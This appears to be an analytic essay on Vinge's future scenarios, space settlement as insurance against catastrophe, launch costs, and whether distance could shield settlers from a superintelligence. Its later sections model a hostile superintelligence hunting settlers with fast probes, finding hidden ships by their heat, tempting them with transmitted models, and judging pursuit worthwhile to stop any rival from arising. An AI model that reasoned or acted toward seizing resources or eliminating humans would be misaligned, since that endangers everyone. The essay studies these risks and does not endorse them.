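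In A Return to MADness, the line turns back because of a nuclear war. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the policy under which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Vinge thought people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when countries might have used tens of thousands of weapons within days, perhaps with no conscious political decision. In the scenario, environmental stress that a singularity might have relieved revives the rivalry between nuclear powers, and they launch their weapons on one "bad afternoon". The survivors return to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge was skeptical of some well-known claims about nuclear winter, but thought that planners on each side keep raising the amount of damage they consider acceptable.

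In the Golden Age, the hopeful scenario, population declines peacefully to about three billion and everybody becomes well off. This happens mainly through education, since Vinge thought that people with hope, information and communication can become wiser than their elites within a generation. He also wanted research on extending healthy life. Early humans probably benefited from having a few members aged 35 to 65, and nobody yet knows what a society could gain from people who are very old but physically young. Someone who expects to be alive in 500 years would also have a personal reason to think that far ahead.

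Vinge feared that The Wheel of Time was much more plausible. In this scenario, nature or technology sooner or later causes a huge disaster, even with the best planning. Civilization falls or staggers, then recovers, and the cycle repeats. The heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from the ruins. Vinge admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep such falls would be or how long recovery would take, except that the worst might kill everyone on Earth.

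Vinge gave no probabilities, so nobody could score these scenarios as Tetlock scored his experts. He had said in 2005 that he distrusted trend lines and single grand projections, and preferred a set of credible scenarios with symptoms that would indicate which one was coming. He conceded that this method does not cover every surprise. But the symptoms make it possible to show that a scenario is wrong, as with the Age of Failed Dreams.

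### A single experiment

Vinge did not know how dangerous nuclear deterrence is, how quickly humanity could recover from a catastrophe, or what very long lives would do to a society. Scenarios help a little with such questions. He thought broad experience was much better, but humanity has "essentially one experiment to observe".

He drew a comparison with the Framingham Heart Study. People cannot reliably learn from one life which diet or habits are dangerous, and their parents' lives add little. In 1948, researchers began following more than 5,000 residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, and recorded who developed heart disease. Within about a decade they could show that people with high blood pressure were at greater risk, which no single patient could have discovered.

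The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence about the yearly risk of one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since then have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk were p a year, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)⁷⁷, which is about 5 percent for a risk of 3.8 percent a year. That chance is low but not implausible, yet a world with that risk would have only about a 2 percent chance of getting through a century without nuclear war. The same record is also what one would expect if the risk were one in ten thousand a year. People who say that deterrence "got us through the 20th century alive" are right, but they cannot tell from this whether the yearly risk is high or low.

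If a hundred separate worlds had the same weapons and a true risk of 1 percent a year, about 54 of them, give or take ten, would have a nuclear war within 77 years. An observer who counted the wars could estimate the annual risk at roughly 0.75 to 1.3 percent. The count would also include worlds where nobody survived, an outcome that people with only one history can never observe in their own past.

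Vinge wanted self-sufficient settlements off Earth partly to gain this kind of experience. He said there could in time be dozens, hundreds or thousands of separate human histories, with people in each settlement sharing what they learned by radio over the centuries. In the Golden Age scenario, people on Earth could also run gentle experiments one after another, for example with population size. But nobody can be sure of living in that scenario, or that an experiment on the only inhabited planet won't end civilization.

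Settlements would be harder to compare than the people in the Framingham study. Those people had much the same biology, while a habitat in the asteroid belt and a country on Earth might fail for different reasons. Worlds that exchange advice would also copy one another's policies, including the mistaken ones. More worlds would supply more cases, but checking a two-century forecast would still take two centuries.

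### Insurance

The other benefit is survival, and it needs far fewer settlements. Suppose each self-sufficient world has a 20 percent chance per century of losing everyone who lives there. A single world then has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of lasting ten centuries. Now suppose there are three such worlds, their disasters are independent, and survivors always resettle a lost world before the next century begins. Humanity then dies out only if all three worlds are lost in the same century, which has a 0.8 percent chance of happening in any given century. The chance of surviving ten centuries rises to 92 percent.

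These numbers are invented, and the 92 percent depends mostly on the assumption that disasters strike each world independently. If there is also a 2 percent chance per century of a disaster that reaches every world, the 92 percent falls to 75, and no number of extra worlds can raise it above 82. An asteroid strike or a plague confined to Earth would spare distant settlements, but a hostile superintelligence might reach them.

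In a note attached to the talk for people who might read it out of context, Vinge said he was not suggesting space settlement "as an alternative to, or evasion of, the Singularity". He thought settlement would probably also matter in a future with a singularity, but in ways nobody can now imagine. Other people have since proposed distance as protection from AI, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

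Vinge credited Stephen Hawking, Freeman Dyson and Martin Rees with bringing the insurance argument back to public attention. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now uses it in a document for investors, justifying its plans for the Moon and Mars partly by the threats that could wipe out civilization. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) records that the company bought xAI, Musk's AI developer, in February. Its shareholders are therefore funding both space settlement, as insurance against a human-scale future going wrong, and AI work that might end that future.

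### Objections and replies

One of the four objections Vinge answered was that looking for safety in space distracts from cleaning up Earth. He thought this view was "beyond logical debate", and a year later added that anyone willing to bet human survival on Earth staying safe must be ignoring twentieth-century science. This is a good reply to people who think Earth will always be safe, but not to those who think governments would save more lives by spending the same money on vaccines, asteroid tracking or arms control, because Vinge did not compare the costs.

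He accepted that the places people want to settle might already belong to someone else. He thought the two most important practical mysteries were the singularity and whether humans are alone in the universe.

He also saw some merit in the objection that a real space program would be dangerous at first. He described cheap access to space as "very close to having a WMD capability" (weapons of mass destruction). The danger lies mostly in what rockets might carry. A kilogram in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometers a second and has the energy of roughly seven kilograms of TNT, so a hundred-tonne load has about a twentieth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A rocket that delivers nuclear warheads is far more dangerous, and the ability to redirect an asteroid would eventually be too. Vinge hoped the short-term risk would be small and thought the long-term gain in safety was worth it.

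The last objection is that nowhere else in the solar system can support a civilization and the stars are too far away. Vinge replied that the asteroid belt might hold more wealth than Earth, and that over ten thousand years or more "the stars are NOT too far". The nearest is 4.2 light-years away. Voyager 1, at about 17 kilometers a second, would need some 75,000 years to cover that distance, which is well beyond Vinge's timescale. A ship at one thousandth of the speed of light, nearly twenty times faster, would take about 4,200 years. That fits his timescale, provided that a community could survive on board for that long. Whether people can live permanently anywhere off Earth is a more serious doubt than the distance.

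### The price of a kilogram in orbit

Vinge thought the practical obstacle to settling space was travelling the first few hundred kilometers from Earth. Beyond that, several propulsion methods look feasible and could make the inner solar system about as accessible as distant continents were to Europeans in the eighteenth century. But launching a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 in 2007, the same as in 1980. At that price, he called talk of humans in space "a doubly gold-plated sham". Payloads had to be tiny and far more compact and reliable than ordinary hardware, which made the payloads themselves very expensive. He urged people to reject any major program for humans in space that did not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

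American prices in general have risen by about 60 percent since 2007, so a fair comparison has to adjust his figures.

| Price to orbit | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Vinge's range in 2007 | 5,000–10,000 |
| The same range in 2026 dollars | 8,000–16,000 |
| Vinge's tenfold cut in 2026 dollars | 800–1,600 |
| A whole Falcon 9 in 2026 | about 3,200 |
| Space for a small satellite on a shared Falcon 9 in 2026 | 7,000 |
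| Starship, if a launch costs $90 million | 600–900 |

Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives the list price of Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, as $74 million. SpaceX says the rocket can lift about 23 tonnes to low orbit, which works out to about $3,200 per kilogram, although it carries less when the company recovers its booster. Adjusted for inflation, the price per kilogram has fallen by a factor of between two and a half and five since Vinge spoke.

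The press often reports much larger cuts in launch costs because writers start from the Space Shuttle. Galinger (2026), in *Starship's real test may begin after launch*, compares the Shuttle's $54,500 per kilogram with $2,700 for Falcon 9, a twentyfold drop. But the Shuttle was exceptionally expensive, and Vinge's range was already far below its cost. The $2,700 figure is also out of date. According to New Space Economy, it comes from a 2018 NASA paper that divided a $62 million price by 22,800 kilograms, and Falcon 9 has become more expensive since.

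Few customers can fill a whole rocket. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) reports that SpaceX charges small customers $7,000 per kilogram for shared flights in 2026, up from $5,000 in 2019, and will charge $7,500 in 2027. Most of the increase to 2026 matches general inflation, so the real price for these customers has not fallen in seven years. Somebody building a settlement would buy whole launches, so the lower whole-launch price is the better guide for Vinge's purpose.

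Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could meet Vinge's target. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its fourteenth flight, and released 26 satellites. SpaceX has published no launch price, but Live in the Future assumes $90 million for 100 to 150 tonnes, or $600 to $900 per kilogram. Any price in that range would meet the looser end of Vinge's target, but Starship would have to carry about 113 tonnes to meet the strict end, $800. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a paper on putting AI data centers in orbit, finds it plausible that the price will fall to $200 or less by the mid-2030s. Brown (2026) notes in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* that projections below $100 depend on reusing the whole rocket, flying it often and filling it each time.

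Past launch prices provide a rough check on these hopes. Space Daily's *Rocket launch costs are falling faster than steamship freight did* (2026) describes a study of orbital launches since 1960, in which the price per kilogram fell by 21.2 percent each time the total cargo ever launched doubled. At that rate, halving the price from $3,200 to $1,600, the easy end of Vinge's target, would take about 2.9 doublings, bringing the total to 7.5 times all the cargo launched so far. Reaching $800 would take about 56 times. Starship might beat the trend because it is a new design. But there must also be demand for that much cargo in orbit, and according to the paper on data centers, sustained growth is unlikely without large new satellite networks from companies other than SpaceX.

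Vinge had suggested that governments and large companies create the demand by offering prizes, or by promising a certain amount of business each year to anyone who reached a given price. He also suggested that NASA return to basic research and leave the rockets to others. He feared that the most likely cause of cheaper launches was an arms race, which was the cause he least wanted. His idea of promising business came closest to what happened. In 2008, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, and the company later became its own largest customer by launching thousands of communications satellites.

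Cheaper launches reduce the cost of a settlement by less than they seem to. If transport to orbit is a fifth of the total cost, cutting it tenfold saves only 18 percent. Vinge's second complaint about expensive launches suggests the saving could be larger, because cheap launches would let builders use heavier, more ordinary equipment. If that halved the cost of everything else, the total would fall by 58 percent. Neither saving makes a settlement independent. Turyshev thinks habitats supplied from Earth could be a realistic aim within ten to twenty years, but writes that the completion of an independent settlement "cannot yet be dated".

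The self-sufficient space settlements that Vinge saw as insurance would therefore take decades to build, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers next year. If that forecast is right, superhuman minds will exist before any settlement is self-sufficient. Working on one now is useful as insurance mainly in case the forecast is wrong or people decide to stop developing AI.

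## Whether distance could keep superintelligence away

Some people want to settle space for a purpose Vinge disclaimed, as a refuge from superintelligence. Even if superhuman minds took over Earth, people far enough away might go on running their own affairs at a human pace, and a planner could still make sense of their future. That would require four things:

- the settlement can survive with no supplies from Earth;
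- no superintelligence follows the settlers;
- the settlers never build one themselves;
- events elsewhere disturb them so little that forecasts of their lives still work.

Vinge's insurance needs only the first.

### Musk and Hassabis

The best-known objection to a refuge on Mars comes from a 2012 conversation at SpaceX's rocket factory between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk said that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

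The New York Times gave a different version, which Gizmodo quotes. In it, Musk wanted to escape "overpopulation and other dangers on Earth", and Hassabis replied that this could succeed only if superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers and wipe them out. The investor Peter Thiel gave a third version in a 2025 interview, excerpted in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025). In Thiel's version, each man says his own project is the most important in the world, and Hassabis adds, "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars."

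Musk falls silent in all three accounts, but for opposite reasons. In Isaacson's, AI is one more danger on Earth and so another reason to leave, while in the other two, leaving doesn't help. Thiel called his version "the rough conversation" and said Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point. Isaacson's reporting partly supports that timing. In the spring of 2023, Musk was still speculating about how much time was left to build a colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilization on Earth, and said that because of AI, "getting to Mars is now far more pressing." He also said he was starting an AI company to make AI safe. UnHerd (2025) quotes Thiel saying that by 2024 Musk believed both the American government and "the woke AI" would follow settlers to Mars.

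Whatever Hassabis said, the objection deserves an answer. But a settlement that can't survive without Earth would fail even if nothing followed it.

### Living without Earth

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that people will not live on Mars soon, and perhaps never will. Falk, in *Book Review*, quotes his reasons: too much radiation, too little gravity, no air, and soil "made of poison". Becker says Mars "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". In *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, his summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club, he also sees virtually no evidence that AI will revolutionize science. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made that opinion out of date, but they don't make Mars more habitable.

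Becker's list shows that Mars is a terrible place to live, but not that people can't live there. A few meters of soil over a habitat, for example, would stop most of the radiation. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith concentrate on what nobody knows. They point out that there is no evidence on whether people can safely bear and raise children in low gravity. The longest stay on the Moon so far, in 1972, lasted about three days. Little is known about sealed habitats either. In the best-known trial, eight people lived for two years inside Biosphere 2, a set of large greenhouses in Arizona. Oxygen in the air fell from about 21 percent to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in, which nobody could have done on Mars. The Weinersmiths recommend decades of research first, followed by settlement on a large scale.

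A settlement cut off from Earth would need a large population because it would have to make its own medicines, pumps and computer chips, along with the machines that make them. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that a society needs between 100 million and a billion people to maintain today's technology. Musk has suggested that a million people could be living on Mars by 2050, which would be at most a hundredth of the number needed if Stross is right. The settlers might get by with simpler technology, but on Mars they could not go back to farming in the open air. Machines could do most of the work instead, but depending on very capable machines would make the settlement less useful as a refuge from them.

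### Whether refuges are worth building

Even a settlement that could survive alone might be a poor use of money. The Economist once called Musk's fear of extinction "claptrap", because diseases and wars kill many people but never everyone. Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary* agrees that the natural risk to the species is small, probably not much more than one in a million a year. But dangers that people create are far more likely, and new ones keep appearing. Even one that spared some people could leave the survivors much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

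According to Practical Ethics, refuges on Earth would cost much less than one on Mars, but distance has advantages. A long voyage is a natural quarantine, and weapons would have to cross interplanetary space. A refuge might also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet, whereas a vaccine works against one disease. A reader replied in the comments that Earth after a nuclear war would still be paradise compared with Mars. The reader added that anybody able to kill the people in every bunker and submarine could easily send a few warheads to Mars.

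Philosophers and political scientists disagree about whether people should settle space at all. Ian Stoner argued that people ought to leave Mars undisturbed so that scientists can study it. Joseph Gottlieb answered in 2019 that lowering the risk of extinction could outweigh that duty, which would make settlement permissible but not obligatory. Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlement would make extinction more likely, because rival worlds could steer asteroids at each other and settlers could develop technologies that governments on Earth had agreed to restrain.

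Other critics ask whom a refuge would save. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz told Becker that the idea of backing up humanity is a way of avoiding responsibility, a "Get Out of Jail Free card". In the fullest recent reply, *We the Living*, another astronomer, Ćirković (2026), argues that nobody on a sinking ship asks "A lifeboat for whom?" before finding out whether the boat floats. He also compares settlement to the eradication of smallpox, which people supported as a benefit to humanity even in countries already free of the disease. He notes that if a disaster destroyed civilization but left survivors, an advanced colony could help them.

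Ćirković is right that the first question should be whether a refuge would work, but he spends most of his paper defending the motive for building one. Deudney's objection is harder to answer because he agrees that humanity's survival is what matters and argues that settling space endangers it.

A hostile superintelligence might seek out survivors, unlike most of the disasters in this dispute. Even Practical Ethics concedes that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave a world alone, though scattered settlements would have more time to respond.

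### The chase

The distance to Mars would delay a superintelligence very little. Spacecraft already make the trip in well under a year, so the distance protects settlers only from a superintelligence that can't build or take over a rocket.

Suppose instead that the settlers leave for the stars. Their ship travels at 1 percent of the speed of light, roughly 175 times as fast as Voyager 1, and nothing sets out after it for a hundred years. By then the ship is one light-year away. A probe then follows at 50 percent of light speed and gains 0.49 light-years on the ship every year. In general, if the ship's speed is v, the probe's is u and the head start is T years, the chase lasts

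vT / (u − v) = (0.01 × 100) / (0.5 − 0.01) ≈ 2.04 years.

The probe would take about two years to catch settlers who had left a century earlier. To reach the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, before the probe, the settlers would need a head start of about 412 years, and the probe could still arrive later.

Speed helps much more than an early start does. At 40 percent of light speed, the same hundred-year lead would last for another 400 years, and a ship as fast as the probe would never lose it. But high speed is harder for settlers to reach, because their ship has to carry people, air, water and shielding, while a probe can be tiny. Settlers also have to slow down to live anywhere, which a probe meant only to hit them doesn't need to do.

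The energy requirements are just as uneven. Accelerating a 10,000-tonne ship to 1 percent of light speed takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, equal to almost 11,000 megatons of TNT. Accelerating a 30-gram probe to half the speed of light takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 100 kilotons, all of which the probe would deliver on impact. Escape takes about 100,000 times as much energy as pursuit, before counting waste or fuel for slowing down.

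The figure of 30 grams comes from *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg asked how few resources a civilization would need to begin settling the reachable universe. They imagined automated machines that take Mercury apart over about three decades and build solar collectors from the material, with each batch powering the work on the next. Once the collectors surrounded the sun, about six hours of its output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach, which is more than 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light. Each probe would carry a machine that could copy itself from local material, and they considered versions weighing from 30 grams to 500 tonnes. Accelerating even the heaviest to that speed would take only as much energy as the sun gives out in about 20 millionths of a second.

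Nick Bostrom had made the same point in *The Superintelligent Will*. Anyone who can build self-copying probes needs to launch only one successful probe to make a large part of the universe available. A wave of colonization would then spread in all directions. If each hop between stars were ten light-years and took 20 years, and the machines then needed another 20 years to make copies, the wave would advance at a quarter of light speed. That is still 25 times as fast as the settlers' ship, and the wave would reach them even if nothing was looking for them.

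Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and a grain of dust is a serious hazard to a spacecraft moving at half the speed of light. Astronomers have also seen no sign of such a wave, which may mean that something usually stops it or that nobody else is out there. In his 1998 replies, Vinge thought that self-destruction would explain this absence better than singularities would. The estimates therefore don't prove that a superintelligence would spread like this, but anyone who counts on distance to keep one away has to assume that a mind much better than ours at engineering will fail at something two researchers could sketch in a paper.

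The settlers might instead try to hide in interstellar space, where a probe would have to find their ship before it could hit it. But every inhabited ship gives off heat. If 10,000 people used 10 kilowatts each, a telescope with a square kilometer of collecting area would receive a few photons from them every second at a distance of one light-year. Today's telescopes are far from capable of this, but a civilization that can take Mercury apart could probably build one that is. A departure that used 11,000 megatons of energy would also be hard to keep secret from minds that inherited Earth's records.

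A superintelligence may not need to send a physical object, since software can travel by radio or laser at the speed of light. In 2024, NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent test data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits a second from about 226 million kilometers away, close to Mars's average distance from Earth. At that rate, an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than four days to transmit. Settlers would have to receive the model and run it, so they could refuse, but they would have to keep refusing even if the superintelligence offered cures for their children's diseases.

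### Whether it would bother

If a superintelligence could catch the settlers, their safety depends on whether it wants to. The simplest hope is that it would prefer to be elsewhere. Vinge suggested that superhuman minds might like the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. The nearest known neutron star is roughly 400 light-years away. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in our part of space. Even a third-rate one could be dangerous to ordinary people.

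In the roboticist Hans Moravec's scenario, humans stay on Earth instead of escaping into space. Vinge describes it as a gradual transition in which "old-style humans get the earth" while fierce competition rules everywhere else. People already know how to live on Earth, and the arrangement would also suit machines, which don't need air. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the sun's light, so machines that wanted energy could leave Earth its share and still have access to almost all of the sun's output.

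Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to spare Earth just because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of its resources. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, which the owner would never miss but still might not give to someone who asked. Minds competing hard in space would also be under pressure to use whatever they could reach. People on Earth would need a promise of protection that the strongest minds could enforce on the rest, and forecasts of human life would depend mostly on how long that promise held.

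A superintelligence might pursue settlers in space to stop them from one day building a rival, even though they would use far less than a whole planet. Suppose it thinks they would build one with probability r, and expects to lose a share L of everything it would otherwise have if they did. Pursuit is then worthwhile whenever r × L is larger than the share that pursuit would use. For a superintelligence that had surrounded the sun with collectors, sending a 30-gram probe would use about a trillionth of the energy it collected in one second. Nearly any chance of a rival would justify that, unless the superintelligence had some reason not to harm people. This reasoning applies the argument that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so it has the same weaknesses.

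Musk told Isaacson that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity, "because we are an interesting part of the universe." Such an AI would find the settlers interesting too, so it would have a motive to follow them. It might also decide that a few thousand people were enough to study.

An AI might also ignore a ship that was leaving for good if it cared only about events on Earth, or only about the next few decades. But people who could limit an AI's goals that reliably could probably make it safe for people on Earth as well. A superintelligence that cared about human beings would not want to hunt the settlers either, but they would have had no need to flee from it. Some might still prefer to live where nobody more intelligent is in charge.

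Distance helps most with disasters that AI causes without becoming a superintelligence. A terrorist group might use AI to design a plague, or a malfunctioning system might start a nuclear war and then stop working when the power failed. Nothing would pursue the survivors, and a self-sufficient settlement would survive just as it would survive an ordinary plague or war. These disasters are good reasons to want settlements as the insurance Vinge described, but none of them involves human-scale life continuing beside a superintelligence.

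### The refuge in Vinge's novels

Vinge had to change the laws of physics to imagine a galaxy where distance puts people out of superintelligence's reach. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a mind's abilities depend on where it is in the galaxy. Near the center, even human thought fails. Earth lies further out in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine can become superhuman. Beyond that, ships can travel faster than light and computers work much better. The superintelligences, called Powers, live furthest out.

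The refuge proposal needs a region like the Slow Zone, which a superintelligence cannot enter without ceasing to be one. Vinge wrote in 1998 that in his stories set there, technical progress levels off within a few hundred years. In one of them, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), interstellar traders plan voyages that last for decades or centuries, and they expect the civilizations they visit to rise and fall. Everything in the book happens at a speed and for reasons that a human reader can follow.

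Distance doesn't protect anyone outside the Slow Zone. In the first novel, researchers at the edge of the Powers' territory wake an ancient, malevolent mind, which spreads through one civilization after another. The heroes stop it by making the Slow Zone surge outward over an enormous region, which also cuts off or kills countless innocent people. As far as physicists know, the laws of nature are the same everywhere in the real galaxy, so a computer that works on Earth will work around another star.

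### What settlers might build

Settlers who escaped one superintelligence would have to avoid making another. They would need computers to run their air supply, and some of them would know a great deal about AI. They would be short of labor and in constant danger, so better machines would always be tempting.

A ban might hold in a single small, isolated settlement, because it would have no rivals and so would lack the competition that Vinge expected to defeat bans on Earth. With several settlements, that competition returns. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance per century of building a superintelligence. A single settlement then has an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting through a thousand years without building one, while the chance that none of ten settlements builds one is 13 percent (0.98¹⁰⁰). Extra worlds protect well against accidents that strike one world at a time but poorly against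 an invention that could spread from the first world to make it, which is part of what worried Deudney.

To enforce a ban on superintelligence everywhere, the settlers would have to watch one another through a government with access to every computer on every world. Messages between stars take years, which would make this difficult. Such a government might be predictable, but it is not clear that people would cross interstellar space to live under it.

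Even if they succeeded, their lives might not be easy to forecast. Populations of large countries are predictable partly because chance events average out. Chance alone typically moves the number of births by about 0.8 percent in a country of a million people with 15,000 births a year, but by about 26 percent in a settlement of a thousand people that expects 15. The death of the settlement's only surgeon could change its history. Forecasters would also have no earlier settlements to compare it with, so for a long time they could not base forecasts on how often similar things had happened.

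To stay isolated, settlers would have to keep out ideas as well as ships and weapons. A superintelligence that never left the solar system could still broadcast inventions, philosophies and entertainment that would change the society of any settlers who listened. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, a settlement on Mars that ran on sunlight would lose its power supply, even if no one intended harm.

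### AI is going first

People who hope to escape AI by leaving Earth also need to reach space before it does. In 2026 the largest effort to settle space became part of the effort to build AI. When SpaceX took over xAI on February 2, Musk wrote that the next step was "scaling to make a sentient sun" that would understand the universe, Fortune (2026) reported. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, and said that data centers in orbit would pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars" and eventually settlement farther out. In the longer text given in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI*, he saw a path to launching a terawatt of computing a year, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity use. Musk had been planning a place that could outlast disasters on Earth in 2012, but he was now proposing to send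 AI into space first and use it to fund the settlers.

Six days later, Musk postponed his Mars plans, writing that a city on the Moon might take less than ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years" (quoted in Fox 5 NY's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon before Mars*, 2026). He had previously planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. After the change, he expected the first Mars flights in about five to seven years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. Countryman reports that SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027, and quotes Musk's explanation that the priority was to secure the future of civilization and "the Moon is faster".

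A settlement on the Moon would be sensible insurance because it would survive most disasters confined to Earth, and help could reach it within days while it was becoming self-sufficient. But it would be a worse refuge from superintelligence than Mars, since a signal from Earth reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds.

Plans for computing in orbit have moved faster. On November 25, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites as data centers, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了* (胡, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the conditions. SpaceX must begin by November 2033, have a tenth of the satellites up two years later, and have half up by November 2038. Each satellite of the first model, AI1,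 will supply 120 kilowatts of computing, about as much as a rack of modern AI servers on the ground. SpaceX expects to launch the first ones in late 2027. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia announced a computing platform on December 1 for the network, which is called Starmind.

A million of these satellites would supply 120 gigawatts. SpaceX may never launch that many, because operators often apply for more than they intend to use, and the economics depend on making Starship cheap to fly. In November the company recovered the rocket's upper stage for the first time, but not its booster. Even a tenth of the network, which is due by November 2035, would supply 12 gigawatts. That date is a few months before the end of the ten years Musk allowed for a city on the Moon. About ten people currently live in orbit, and nobody lives further out.

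The satellites would orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up and depend on factories on Earth to keep replacing them, so for now AI is no more self-sufficient in space than people are. But AI has the easier task, because a computer needs power, cooling and some protection from radiation, and it can spend a nine-month voyage switched off. Settlers would need things that no one yet knows how to supply without Earth. On Musk's plan, they would also travel with a company that develops AI, to bases funded by AI. AI has already done some work on Mars from a distance, when NASA engineers used Anthropic's Claude in December 2025 to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover.
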